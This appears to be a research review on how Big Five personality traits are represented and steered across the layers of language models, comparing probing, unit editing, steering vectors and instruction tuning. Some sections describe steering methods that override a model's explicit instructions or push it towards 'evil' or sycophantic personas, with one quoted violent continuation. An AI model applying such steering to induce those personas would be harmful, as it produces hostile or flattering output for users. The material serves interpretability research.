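Researchers can change a model's apparent personality by altering its activations while it writes, and the best results come close to fine-tuning. But most of these edits involve thousands of units or every layer at once, so their success reveals little about where a trait is represented. Editing a single layer can have much less effect. Harada and Hamada edited layer 16 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a probe then detected the intended trait in over 80% of cases for some traits, but the model's answers hardly changed.

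### Making the probe name a different trait

In Harada and Hamada's experiments, the task is still to name the trait that a BFI-2 statement describes. The researchers pick a wrong answer as the target, such as Agreeableness for "Leaves a mess, doesn't clean up", and edit the model's units to produce it. They do this in two ways:

- Boosting sets the units selective for the target trait to the 99th percentile of their values on statements about that trait.
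- Suppressing sets the units selective for the correct trait to the 1st percentile of their values on statements about other traits.

Each trait has only 12 statements, so boosting sets every Agreeableness unit to about its highest activation across the Agreeableness statements. No real statement would activate all of the units that strongly at once.

The edit succeeds if the answer becomes "Agreeableness". If the answer changes to another wrong trait, such as Extraversion, the researchers count it as spillover. They test the probe only on statements it classified correctly before the edit.

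At layer 16, boosting alone moved the probe towards the target with little spillover. Suppressing alone mostly caused spillover, with about one success for every four cases of spillover. If suppression made the probe drop the correct trait and choose evenly among the other four, we would expect one success for every three cases of spillover, so suppression doesn't seem to favour the target. Combining boosting and suppression worked best and produced the success rates above 80%.

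Harada and Hamada edit the "top 30%" of units, but they are inconsistent about what this is a percentage of. If they mean 30% of all units in the layer, each trait has about 4,300 units, and boosting one trait while suppressing another changes more than half of the layer. Many of these units may have little to do with either trait. The probe is also applied to the edited layer. It was trained to recognise the activity that Agreeableness statements produce, and boosting exaggerates that activity. Setting the same number of random units to their own extremes would show how much the choice of units matters, but the paper reports no such comparison.

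### Making the model name a different trait

To change the model's own answer, Harada and Hamada edited the top 30% of units across the whole network, which would be about 138,000 units per trait. They made the edit only at the step where the model produces the trait name. Success rates reached roughly 50% at best and varied a lot between traits:

- Extraversion was the easiest label to produce, with relatively little spillover.
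- Agreeableness and Negative Emotionality were possible to produce, but spillover was about as common as success, and the model often answered "Extraversion" instead.
- Conscientiousness and Open-Mindedness changed least.

Harada and Hamada suggest that the edits drift towards Extraversion because its units overlap more with those of other traits. A simpler possibility is that the model defaults to one label when its activations are badly disturbed. If that label is Extraversion, this would explain both the drift and why Extraversion seemed the easiest trait to induce. Editing random units would help test this too, because it should produce the same drift if this explanation is right.

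When the researchers edited only layer 16, the model's answer almost never changed as intended. They think processing elsewhere in the network counteracts the edit. The edit may also have missed the part of the vector that the model uses for its answer. With 4,096 weights and only 60 statements, many different probes would classify the statements equally well. An edit only has to cross the boundary of the one probe the researchers trained, and later layers may rely on something else.

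Even a successful edit here only makes the model mislabel a statement, so it doesn't show that boosting Agreeableness units would make the model's responses kinder.

### Pushing every layer across a boundary

Ju and colleagues did change the manner of a model's answers. They told models to adopt one personality, then tried to make them express another by using the probes they had trained at every layer. For each token that the model writes, and at each layer, they check whether the probe already predicts the new personality. If it doesn't, they add this vector to the layer's activations:

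Δ = (t − (w·h + b)) / ‖w‖ × w / ‖w‖

Here h is the current vector, and w and b are the probe's weights and constant for the new personality. The probe's current score is w·h + b, and t is the score for the probability the researchers want. For a probability of 0.9, t is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If the current score is −3 and w has a length of 2, the edit moves the vector by (2.2 + 3)/2 = 2.6 units in the direction of w. This is the shortest move that gives the required score.

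A separately trained text classifier then judged which personality each answer expressed. These are the success rates for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Personality in the prompt | Edited towards neuroticism | Edited towards extraversion | Edited towards agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | – | 88% | 3% |
| Extraversion | 96% | – | 35% |
| Agreeableness | 78% | 100% | – |

The exact percentages fit samples of 60 to 73 answers, so the 3% for neurotic to agreeable is probably 2 answers out of 60. The same edit also almost always failed in the two other models the researchers tested, with success rates of 2% and 3%. IKE, a rival method that uses examples in the prompt, succeeded 10% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, though it did far worse than the edits on average.

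Ju and colleagues attribute the difficulty to distance, because neurotic and agreeable prompts form clusters that lie far apart in the middle layers, with extraversion between them. But the distance is the same in both directions, and going from agreeable to neurotic worked 78% of the time. The two least successful edits both aim for agreeableness. An agreeable opinion of Murano may have few features that a classifier can recognise, and a warm, enthusiastic answer could easily count as extraverted, whereas a neurotic answer full of sighs and gulps is much harder to misclassify.

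The edits modestly reduced general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, fell from 64.8% to between 63.2% and 63.5%. Answers took about three times as long to produce.

The method edits every layer where the probe doesn't yet predict the new personality, so its success can't show which layers matter. Counting the edits at each layer could show this with almost no extra work, because the counts would show how far an early change persists. For example, if an edit at layer 8 were enough for the probes at all later layers to predict the new personality, the method would make no further edits for that token.

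### As good as fine-tuning, or as good as a prompt?

Deng and colleagues edit the units that fire at different rates in high-pole and low-pole answers. To make Llama-3-8B-Instruct more agreeable, they stop the low-pole units from going above zero and add an amount to each high-pole unit:

added amount = 1.4 × a₉₅ × f(δ)

The value a₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the unit's normal activation, so the method adds more to units with larger normal activations. The weight f increases with δ, the difference in firing rate. It is 0.38 when δ is 10 percentage points, 0.5 at 15 points and 0.92 at 40 points. A unit with a δ of 15 points and an a₉₅ of 2 would gain 1.4 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.4. To make the model disagreeable, the researchers swap the two groups of units.

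ChatGPT rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each answer expressed the intended pole, and the researchers added the average ratings for the two poles, for a maximum of 10. An unedited model scores about 6 because it gives the same answers whichever pole is intended, and an answer that gets 4 for agreeableness will get about 2 for disagreeableness. Zheng and colleagues measured 5.99 for unedited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

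| Trait | Edited units | Fine-tuning | Detailed prompt | One-line prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 8.50 | 9.66 | 9.21 | 6.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 9.25 | 9.23 | 9.24 | 9.24 |
| Extraversion | 9.86 | 9.86 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Agreeableness | 9.64 | 9.87 | 9.68 | 9.72 |
| Neuroticism | 9.92 | 9.42 | 9.54 | 7.18 |
| Average | 9.43 | 9.61 | 9.43 | 8.39 |

Deng and colleagues emphasise that their method nearly matches fine-tuning. It also exactly matches a prompt that describes the personality in detail, which requires no access to the model's units. Five human judges ranked the answers from five methods (1 is best). The top three were again close, at 2.27 for edited units, 2.32 for the detailed prompt and 2.37 for fine-tuning. Editing units has a clearer advantage when traits are combined. In one example, a model told to be both extraverted and neurotic mostly sounded extraverted, while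 editing both sets of units produced an answer that was excited and worried at once.

*Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models* also compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a smaller Gemma model. Fine-tuning brought out the traits most strongly but made the models worse at other tasks, while prompting had almost no such side effects. Openness was the hardest trait to control, which fits the table above. But agreeableness was the most resistant to prompting in that paper, whereas in Deng and colleagues' experiment a one-line prompt worked better for agreeableness than for any other trait, so how hard a trait is to change seems to depend heavily on the test.

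### Fewer units and less damage?

Zheng and colleagues tested whether so many units have to change. Their method changes about 0.5% of the units in layers 12–31, or around 1,400 per trait, compared with 43,000 for Deng and colleagues' method. It adds a multiple of the average difference between high-pole and low-pole prompts to those units for the high pole, and subtracts it for the low pole. The trait score fell only slightly, from 9.43 to 9.11.

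The researchers then tested the edited models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. A weighted version of their method pushes units harder if they differ more clearly between the poles. The table lists the average accuracy loss across the five traits, in percentage points.

| Method | Tested by | Loss, high pole | Loss, low pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | 1.0 | 2.6 |
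| Deng and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | 16.0 | 40.8 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | 10.3 | 5.1 |
| Zheng and colleagues, weighted | Zheng and colleagues | 7.1 | 5.9 |

In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the smaller edit does much less damage, especially for the low pole. But the first two rows give very different results for the same method, model and benchmark. For low Openness, Deng and colleagues report a loss of 4.1 points, while Zheng and colleagues report a loss of 66 points, which would leave the model solving about 9% of the problems. The two teams may have used different prompts or different rules for finding the final number in an answer. A model edited to be incurious might dismiss the question, or solve the problem without giving the result in the expected form, and either would count as wrong.

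The two methods also weren't compared at equal strength. Zheng and colleagues measured the losses from their own method at a strength of 0.8, where the uniform version's trait score is 8.02, compared with 9.11 for Deng and colleagues' method. If an unedited model scores about 6, the uniform version produces roughly 60% of the change that Deng and colleagues' method does. The weaker edit could therefore account for some of the smaller loss in arithmetic. At a strength of 1, the trait score rises to 8.59, but the fluency of the answers falls from 9.85 to 9.33 out of 10.

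On other tests, the smaller edit has no clear advantage. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the uniform version lost 6.2 points for the high pole and 8.2 for the low pole, compared with 5.1 and 6.5 for Deng and colleagues' method. Changing fewer units doesn't guarantee less damage, because each unit can have a large effect and may also be involved in other tasks.

Changing more than 0.5% of the units did little to strengthen the trait further. At a strength of 1, changing 0.1% of the units gave a trait score of 7.55, 0.5% gave 8.59, and 3% gave 8.68 but made the text noticeably less fluent. Zheng and colleagues select the units with the largest average differences between the poles and then add those same differences, so the first units selected are also changed the most. The small gain after 0.5% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the top 0.5% of units specialize in personality.

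### Which layers are best for steering?

Deng and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence in an appendix. For Agreeableness and Neuroticism, they edited the units in one layer at a time, then in blocks of five consecutive layers. Editing units in the middle layers changed the model's personality the most, and those in the "bottom" layers, presumably the ones nearest the input, also mattered. Editing all the layers worked better than editing any single block.

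This is surprising because most of the personality units found are in the deeper layers, where changing them evidently has less effect. Many units in the last layers may only help to pick words. An edit at layer 12 can also influence the next 19 layers, whereas an edit at layer 30 can influence only one. That makes the middle layers a good place to intervene, but it doesn't prove that the trait is represented there more than elsewhere.

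Frising and Balcells steered Llama 3.3 70B by adding a trait's direction to the activations at the last token of the prompt, and saw no systematic difference between layers. They contrast this with *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which steered tendencies such as sycophancy and "evil" and got the best results in middle-to-late layers. The disagreement may not mean much, because Frising and Balcells mention their result in a single sentence without figures, and their main test was coarse. The model picked the five statements that suited it best from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. Its choices changed in sudden steps as the steering got stronger, so the test could easily have missed small differences between layers.

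In more recent comparisons, steering tends to work best at layers past the middle but before the end. *PERSONA* tested five layers and got the best results at layer 20 of 28. Geng and colleagues' trait map also matched human ratings best at that layer, so the same layer can be best for both reading and steering traits. In Wang and colleagues' work on emotions, the best layers for reading and steering were several apart.

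The best layer may also depend on the trait and the prompt. Bhandari and colleagues shift each layer slightly in a trait's direction and measure how much the next-word probabilities change. They choose the most sensitive layer for each trait, then combine it with a layer chosen for each prompt, giving the fixed layer 80% of the weight and the prompt-specific layer 20%.

This approach finds layers where a push changes the output, but the change may be unrelated to the trait. A layer could rank highly because a push there makes the model write "a" instead of "the". Bhandari and colleagues check that the final steering direction brings out the right pole of the trait, but only after ranking the layers.

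Comparisons between layers also depend on the size of the push. Bhandari and colleagues push with a vector of fixed length, whatever the length of the activations. In Shin's measurements, activations grew from a length of about 28 at layer 24 to about 74 at the end of the network, so a push of length 8 would be about 29% of the activation's length at layer 24 but about 11% at the end. A late layer could therefore seem unresponsive just because the push was relatively small. Scaling the push to the typical activation length at each layer would make the comparison fairer.

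### Why a readable layer can be a poor place to steer

A probe and a steering vector depend on different properties of a layer. Suppose y is the model's score for a warm word minus its score for a cold one. If we add a small push of size ε in the direction v to a layer's vector h, y changes by about

Δy ≈ ε × (g · v)

The gradient g gives the effect on y of a small change in each entry of h, which depends on what the layers above do with h. A probe relies instead on how h differs between agreeable and disagreeable text, which depends on what the layers below have added. h can therefore differ strongly between the two kinds of text along a direction that has almost no effect on y, because no later layer uses that direction.

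The first few layers may not represent the trait yet, and later layers may overwrite whatever researchers add there. The trait may be very easy to read in the last layer, but no layers remain to turn a general push towards agreeableness into suitable words. This would explain why steering often works best somewhere in between.

Zhang and colleagues' layer-23 feature for Conscientiousness shows the same gap, since it distinguished the poles well but had little effect when amplified.

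Two directions for the same trait can also differ in how well they steer the model. Frising and Balcells' last-token directions separated adjectives well, but steering with the one for Extraversion didn't work reliably. By contrast, increasing the strength of the Extraversion direction computed from the average over the whole prompt steadily shifted the model's choices from introverted to extraverted statements. Steering therefore depends on choosing a direction that the model uses, as well as the right layer.

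The prompt can also counteract steering. When Frising and Balcells added a description of an extraverted character, steering no longer had any visible effect. Even without a description, it did little to open-ended answers. Ju and colleagues, by contrast, used steering to override explicit instructions in most cases. One likely reason is that they corrected every token as the model wrote it, while Frising and Balcells changed only the last token of the prompt. Attention lets each new token draw on the character description again, so a single change may soon have little influence.

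### Why editing thousands of units says little about location

Deng and colleagues edit about 42,000 units across the network to change Agreeableness. If only 200 of them, all in layer 14, affected the model's manner, editing all 42,000 would still make the model more agreeable, and we could not tell from that result that the other units were irrelevant.

Alternatively, no particular unit may be essential. An instruction to be agreeable shifts the residual stream, and thousands of units respond a little to the shift. Adding those small responses back should move the stream in roughly the same direction as the instruction did. If so, a random half of the 42,000 units would move the stream about half as far as the full set, as would the other half, and the edit would work much like adding a single steering vector.

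Researchers could tell these cases apart by comparing the effects of random groups of units, then comparing the effects of units grouped by layer. If the random groups all had similar effects but one block of layers had a much larger effect than the others, that block would be a good candidate for where the trait influences the answer. Deng and colleagues have done part of this with their layer tests, but those tests don't show how much of the difference between blocks comes from the number of units in each.

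All these edits also test only whether changing the units is enough to produce a trait. Researchers could test whether the units are necessary by instructing the model to be agreeable while holding them at their average values. If its answers were just as agreeable as when the units were free to change, the 42,000 units would be one way of producing agreeableness, but the model would have to be following the instruction some other way.

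## Does instruction tuning change where traits are represented?

Instruction tuning changes how readily a model expresses a trait, but there is little sign that it moves the trait to different layers. Harada and Hamada tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results can't show whether traits were equally easy to read at the same depth before tuning. Ju and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions at every layer for three Big Five traits and found mostly small differences, in varying directions. Most other comparisons cover emotions, or tendencies such as "evil". They suggest that base models already contain much of what tuned models represent, and that tuning alters the last layers most.

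### Four models before and after tuning

Ju and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the base and tuned versions of four models. The scores are V-information, which reflects how confidently a probe can identify which of three personalities a prompt specifies. The maximum is about 1.099. Each cell gives the base model's score, then the tuned model's.

| Layers | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | InternLM 7B |
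|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.406 → 0.417 | 0.333 → 0.452 | 0.503 → 0.566 | 0.346 → 0.317 |
| 4–7 | 0.917 → 0.881 | 0.982 → 0.873 | 0.976 → 0.931 | 0.924 → 0.919 |
| 8–11 | 1.003 → 1.044 | 1.049 → 1.014 | 0.920 → 1.042 | 1.006 → 1.031 |
| 12–15 | 1.079 → 1.098 | 1.080 → 1.088 | 0.916 → 1.081 | 0.971 → 1.036 |
| 16–19 | 1.081 → 1.100 | 1.086 → 1.096 | 1.008 → 1.097 | 0.995 → 1.020 |
| 20–23 | 1.083 → 1.099 | 1.080 → 1.097 | 1.075 → 1.098 | 1.029 → 1.052 |
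| 24–27 | 1.081 → 1.099 | 1.080 → 1.097 | 1.074 → 1.098 | 1.074 → 1.055 |
| 28–31 | 1.089 → 1.099 | 1.089 → 1.096 | – | 1.083 → 1.047 |

In layers 4–7, the base model scores higher in all four pairs. In later layers, the tuned model usually leads, by 1–3% according to Ju and colleagues. In Qwen 2.5, it leads by about 18% in layers 12–15, because the base model's score falls after layer 7 and doesn't recover until layers 16–19. But in InternLM, the base model leads by about 3% in the last four layers.

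The base models' lead in layers 4–7 is weak evidence that tuning delays the representation of traits. If tuning made no difference, either the base models or the tuned models would lead in all four pairs one time in eight. Three of the four tuned models are ahead in layers 0–3. Averaged over the first eight layers, the base and tuned versions differ by less than 0.02 in every pair.

The apparent effect of tuning on depth also depends on the threshold. If we say that a model encodes the personality at the first block of four layers to reach 90% of the maximum, tuning shifts that block from layers 16–19 to layers 8–11 in Qwen 2.5 and doesn't change it in the other three models. With a threshold of 80%, the block stays the same in Qwen 2.5 and shifts one block later in Llama 2.

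The same results allow a fifth comparison, with Vicuna 1.5 7B, another assistant made from Llama 2 7B. Its developers trained it on example conversations, without the preference training that Meta used for its chat version. Vicuna scores 0.696 in layers 4–7, compared with 0.982 for the base model and 0.873 for Meta's assistant, and it never scores clearly higher than the base model in later layers. Two assistants made from the same base model can therefore differ more from each other than most of the tuned models differ from their base versions.

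### Little room left for improvement

From layer 12 on, the base versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 2 score between 1.08 and 1.09, so tuning could raise their scores by at most about 1.8%, however much it changes the representation. In these layers, the probe typically gives the correct personality a probability of about 0.98 in the base version of Llama 3.1 and more than 0.99 in the tuned version. This small increase removes nearly all of the remaining uncertainty.

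In layers 12–15, the typical probability of the correct personality is far enough below the maximum in the base versions of Qwen 2.5 and InternLM for a larger difference to show. With instruction tuning, it rises from 0.83 to 0.98 in Qwen 2.5 and from 0.88 to 0.94 in InternLM.

Even these gains may have little to do with personality, because the probes may only be detecting a copy of the instruction. Tuning trains a model to act on instructions, which could make it more likely to copy information about the word "neuroticism" into its representation at the end of the prompt. Running the favourite-fruit prompts on the base and tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 would show whether the gain is specific to personality.

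Prompt format could matter too. Chat models normally receive prompts wrapped in special markers. If Ju and colleagues used those markers only for the tuned models, the last input token would be a marker in the tuned model and an ordinary word or punctuation mark in the base model. Some of the difference between the curves would then come from reading different tokens.

### Persona vectors early in pretraining

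In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when Olmo 3 7B acquires such representations. They tested 17 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens into pretraining. They looked for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

A persona vector is a direction in the residual stream. Like Geng and colleagues' trait directions, it is the average activation for text showing a trait minus the average for text showing its opposite.

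Researchers usually get the text by instructing an assistant to behave in a certain way, but base models don't reliably follow instructions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead described a character called Alex, for example as malicious or kind, and had the model continue a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". Another model rated each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 50 on both.

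They then steered the model by adding the vector at one layer while it wrote:

h′ = h + c × μ × v/‖v‖

Here v is the persona vector, μ is the average length of the activations at that layer in the model being steered, and c sets the strength. With c = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation. Scaling by μ makes checkpoints comparable even though their activations differ greatly in length.

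The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. At 21 billion tokens, the model without steering continued a sentence about Alex's business competitors with an ordinary remark about producing things that nobody else could. When steered towards evil, it wrote that "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them". Vectors made from random numbers or shuffled labels had between a tenth and a third of the effect of the real vectors.

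The traits appeared at different times. Evil reached its full steering effect very early, while humour was still hard to bring out at the end of pretraining. These times are upper limits because the method needs coherent text that shows the trait, and an earlier checkpoint might already have the direction but not write well enough for anyone to extract it.

### An early direction that still works on the assistant

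Moskvoretskii and colleagues also used the vectors from base checkpoints to steer the finished assistant, Olmo 3 7B Instruct. Even vectors from very early checkpoints had an effect, and later ones generally worked better. The researchers conclude that the tuned model inherits these directions from pretraining rather than learning them during tuning.

However, the earliest vectors have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. This similarity is far higher than chance would produce, but when researchers push a model along an early vector, only about 30% of the push goes in the direction of the final vector.

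That 30% may be enough, or several different directions may produce the same trait. A further experiment supports the second explanation. The researchers extracted the evil vector from the final base model in three ways, using character descriptions, dialogues and short stories. The three vectors had pairwise cosines below 0.5, yet each raised the evil score by 10 to 13 points on average, from about 2. So an early vector can steer the assistant without being the direction the assistant uses.

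The results for Apertus-8B, another open model, are similar but less clear-cut. Vectors already exist in its earliest available checkpoint, but that checkpoint comes after 1.4% of pretraining, too late to test how early they form. Most of these vectors still steer the tuned version. However, evil vectors from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens have almost no effect on it. It seems that either the evil vector changed late in pretraining or tuning left the assistant responsive only to the later version.

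A base model can also contain a direction that it cannot turn into behaviour. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) examined a direction linked to broad misbehaviour in Qwen2.5. The direction was readable in the base model, but steering along it mostly made the text incoherent. The contrast with Moskvoretskii and colleagues' results may come from the prompts, since a base model is trained to continue text, such as a story about Alex, and not to answer a user.

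### Which training step changes a trait?

Developers tuned Olmo 3 in steps, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues could test the model after each one. After supervised fine-tuning, steering worked less well for impoliteness but better for the other three traits. The researchers attribute the decline for impoliteness to the polite tone of the example answers, and the improvement for the others to traits being easier to extract from a model that follows instructions.

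Steering towards evil and sycophancy became less effective only after preference training (DPO). The last step, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, reduced the effects only slightly further, which is expected because it rewards correct answers, not a friendly tone.

These changes concern a trait's strength, not its depth. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used layer 16 for three of the traits in Olmo 3 and layer 20 for humour, at every checkpoint. If tuning had made the impolite direction readable ten layers earlier, the study would have missed it. The traits also aren't the Big Five, although impoliteness is close to the low pole of respectfulness, a facet of Agreeableness in the BFI-2. The researchers could run the generated text they already have through each checkpoint again and extract a vector at every layer, which would show when a direction forms and at what depth.

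### Agreeable characters in base models

Lu and colleagues provide evidence that involves agreeableness more directly. Their "Assistant Axis" is the difference between a tuned model's average activations when it answers as itself and when it plays other characters. They extracted it from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then used it to steer the base versions.

Base models continue text, so Lu and colleagues gave them openings such as "I would describe myself as" and collected 400 completions at each steering strength. Steering towards the assistant end made both models more often mention agreeable traits such as being friendly, kind or helpful. Only Gemma's completions became less extraverted and less neurotic, and only Llama's became less open.

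The direction that separates the assistant from other characters is already linked to agreeableness before tuning. That direction came from the tuned model, however, so this link doesn't prove that it is important in the base model. Lu and colleagues checked this for Gemma by running the tuned model's role-play answers through the base model. The main directions in which the characters differed were nearly identical in the two versions.

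That similarity is limited evidence. Both versions processed the same answers, which the tuned model had written, so the test shows that the base model represents the differences between the characters, but not that it could have played them equally well. Lu and colleagues also worked mainly at the middle layer, where two models could have matching directions even if one had formed them at a much earlier layer.

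### Emotions appear at the same depth

The closest test of whether tuning changes the depth of representations is on emotions rather than personality traits. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, compared base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. All six models read the same 205,200 short stories, each written to depict one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, Hollowell averaged a model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all stories, and removed directions that also varied in emotionally neutral dialogue.

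At about two-thirds of each network's depth, tuning changed little. The main direction of variation correlated with how pleasant people find the emotions, at 0.71–0.72 in the base models and 0.76–0.78 in the tuned ones. The second direction's correlation with human ratings of how activated or calm an emotion is fell by between 0.02 and 0.14. Hollowell had decided in advance to count only an average change of at least 0.15 across the three model sizes, and neither direction's correlation changed that much.

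Hollowell then measured at which layer an emotion's direction starts to favour the word for that emotion. This means applying the model's final scoring step to the direction and ranking the word among all 256,000 tokens. In the two smaller sizes, the typical emotion word is among the top 10,000 from the first layer. In the 27-billion-parameter models, it stays outside the top 10,000 until layer 23 of 46, then enters in a single step. The base and tuned versions make this jump at the same layer.

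This result is good evidence that tuning did not change the depth of at least one property of emotions. But the test finds the layer where a direction lines up with an output word, which may be later than the first layer where a probe could detect the emotion. The models were also given only stories, without a chat format or an instruction to adopt a mood.

The measured effect of tuning could depend heavily on the type of text. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B on web text and on instructions. The two versions had similar activations at corresponding depths on web text, but differed in the later layers on instructions. Hollowell's experiment used stories, which are more like web text than like requests to an assistant, so it could underestimate how much tuning changes the model in normal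 use.

### Tuning changes the last layers most

Hollowell found that the difference between base and tuned emotion directions grows from the first third of the network to the last at every model size, although in the largest model the late increase depends on the final layer. Studies of supervised fine-tuning find a similar pattern. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of Olmo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One of its measures, centered kernel alignment, shows how closely the similarities among a set of texts in one model match those in another, with 1 meaning a complete match.

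For the largest Olmo 2 model, kernel alignment between the two versions stays above 0.98 up to layer 56 and drops to about 0.94 by the last layer. The distance between their average activations changes much more, staying below 1 for most of the network and then rising above 12. Part of that increase could reflect longer vectors in later layers, as with Cintas and colleagues' distances between personas. Kernel alignment doesn't depend on overall vector length, so it is the better guide, and it shows a modest change in the late layers.

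The changes to the weights follow the same pattern. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 12 base models on ten datasets, producing more than 1,000 models. The weights changed most in the upper layers, but the size of the change correlated most strongly with better test results about 60% of the way up the network. From that depth on, activations also varied in more dimensions than before tuning, while the lower half of the network stayed almost the same.

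If personality follows this pattern, tuning should have little effect on the early layers in which Harada and Hamada could already read the traits. But both fine-tuning studies cover only supervised training, and preference training could have a different effect. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) applied preference training to some layers while freezing the rest. Training the bottom layers helped substantially, while training the top layers helped only a little.

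This result doesn't necessarily contradict the others. A change in the bottom layers affects every layer above them, so training only those layers can be effective even if unrestricted training would mostly change the top. But the result means we can't assume preference training leaves the early layers unchanged. Measuring each layer's activations before and after the DPO step in Olmo 3 would settle the question for that model.

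### Is agreeableness more like truthfulness or refusal?

How much tuning changes a representation also depends on what it represents. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and tuned versions of several models, including Llama 3.1 8B. To find where a model uses a fact, they gave it a false statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and replaced one activation with the corresponding activation from a true statement. If the model then became more likely to call the false statement true, that layer and token mattered to its answer.

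The resulting maps of layers and tokens were almost identical before and after tuning, with correlations of 0.98 or higher across seven datasets for Llama. The researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero, which hides weak effects but would not hide a major shift in depth. The direction that separates true from false statements also remained after tuning. A probe trained on the base model was about as accurate on the tuned model as one trained on the tuned model.

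By contrast, adding the base model's refusal direction to the tuned model made it refuse only 8% of the harmless requests in the test, while adding the tuned model's own refusal direction made it refuse all of them. Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, and this training seems to have produced a direction that the base model didn't have in the same form.

Agreeableness could resemble either case. Base models are trained on many descriptions of kind and unkind people, so they probably represent the trait before tuning, as they do truth. But developers also train assistants to be friendly, which could create a separate direction for the assistant's own tone. Lu and colleagues' steering results favour the first possibility, because the assistant's direction is already associated with friendliness in base models. A more direct test would extract an Agreeableness direction from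 each layer of a base model and compare its effect on the tuned model with the effect of the tuned model's own direction.

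## Do rewards for cooperative answers explain why agreeableness appears earliest?

On present evidence, rewards for cooperative answers probably don't explain why agreeableness appears earliest. Instruction-tuned models score higher than base models on self-reported agreeableness, but tuning seems to affect Openness and Neuroticism at least as much, yet units for those two traits are scarce in the early layers. Other explanations, such as the wording of the questionnaire, don't involve rewards.

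Harada and Hamada propose this explanation in a single sentence, calling the many early Agreeableness units "consistent with the incentives of instruction tuning". They didn't check this against a base model. Their paper also doesn't quite support "earliest", because it contrasts Agreeableness only with Negative Emotionality and Open-Mindedness.

The explanation needs three premises:

- Instruction tuning rewards agreeable behaviour.
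- This reward creates units that recognise statements about Agreeableness, or moves them to other layers.
- It does so in the earliest layers.

### Are tuned models more agreeable?

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave the Big Five Inventory, the predecessor of the BFI-2, to six base models and their tuned versions. Llama-3-8B was one of them. Each model answered every item 27 times, with different system prompts and different amounts of randomness. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to predict from the trait scores whether a set of answers came from a tuned model. Leaving out some terms, it looks like this:

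log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + 1.48 O + 0.74 A − 1.20 N − 0.61 C − 0.12 E

Here p is the probability that the model is tuned, and each letter is a trait score in standard deviations. Each additional standard deviation of Agreeableness multiplies the odds that a model is tuned by about 2.1 (e^0.74), and each additional standard deviation of Openness multiplies them by 4.4. The Agreeableness coefficient is barely statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 1.44, and the coefficients for Conscientiousness and Extraversion are not significant.

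According to the paper, tuned models are about 1.5 standard deviations higher in Openness, 0.5 higher in Agreeableness and 1 lower in Neuroticism. These figures seem to be rounded regression coefficients, which measure how much each trait helps to identify tuned models once the other scores are known, rather than differences between averages. If Openness and Agreeableness always rose together, Openness could have a large coefficient and Agreeableness a coefficient of zero, even though both had risen. The paper's plot of average scores shows changes in the same directions, so tuned models probably do give more agreeable answers, but the size of the change is uncertain.

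Part of the change may come from models learning to answer questionnaires coherently. A base model that picked numbers at random would average 3 out of 5 on every trait, and any coherent way of answering would move its scores away from 3. Tuned models' answers did vary less on all five traits except Agreeableness, which is a little surprising if tuning specifically targets that trait.

Agreeable answers to a questionnaire also don't guarantee agreeable behaviour. Han and colleagues told tuned models to adopt an agreeable persona, and the models' self-reported Agreeableness rose sharply. But when a user disagreed with them about a moral dilemma, the models were hardly more likely to give in. Giving in is only one form of agreeableness, so the persona may still have affected their behaviour in other ways.

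### What do reward models prefer?

Examining the reward itself tests the first premise more directly. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten public reward models, which score answers during preference training. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers then looked for words about communion (relationships with others, such as "love") and agency (individual goals, such as "success").

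The ten highest-scoring tokens in reward models built on Google's Gemma included an average of five communion words and no agency words. In those built on Llama, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. Both groups gave high scores to warm words, which supports the premise, but the pattern was less clear in the Llama group. The pretrained Gemma and Llama models differ in the same way, before any tuning.

Christian and colleagues also trained a Gemma and a Llama reward model on the same set of about 77,000 human preferences. During training, the Llama model raised its scores for communion words such as "families" and "compromises". The Gemma model lowered its scores for words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers" and raised its score for "choice". Training seems to have moved both models towards a similar balance, which made Gemma less focused on communion. But these scores were for one-word answers,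 which are very different from a conversation, and a reward model could still strongly prefer a friendly tone in longer replies.

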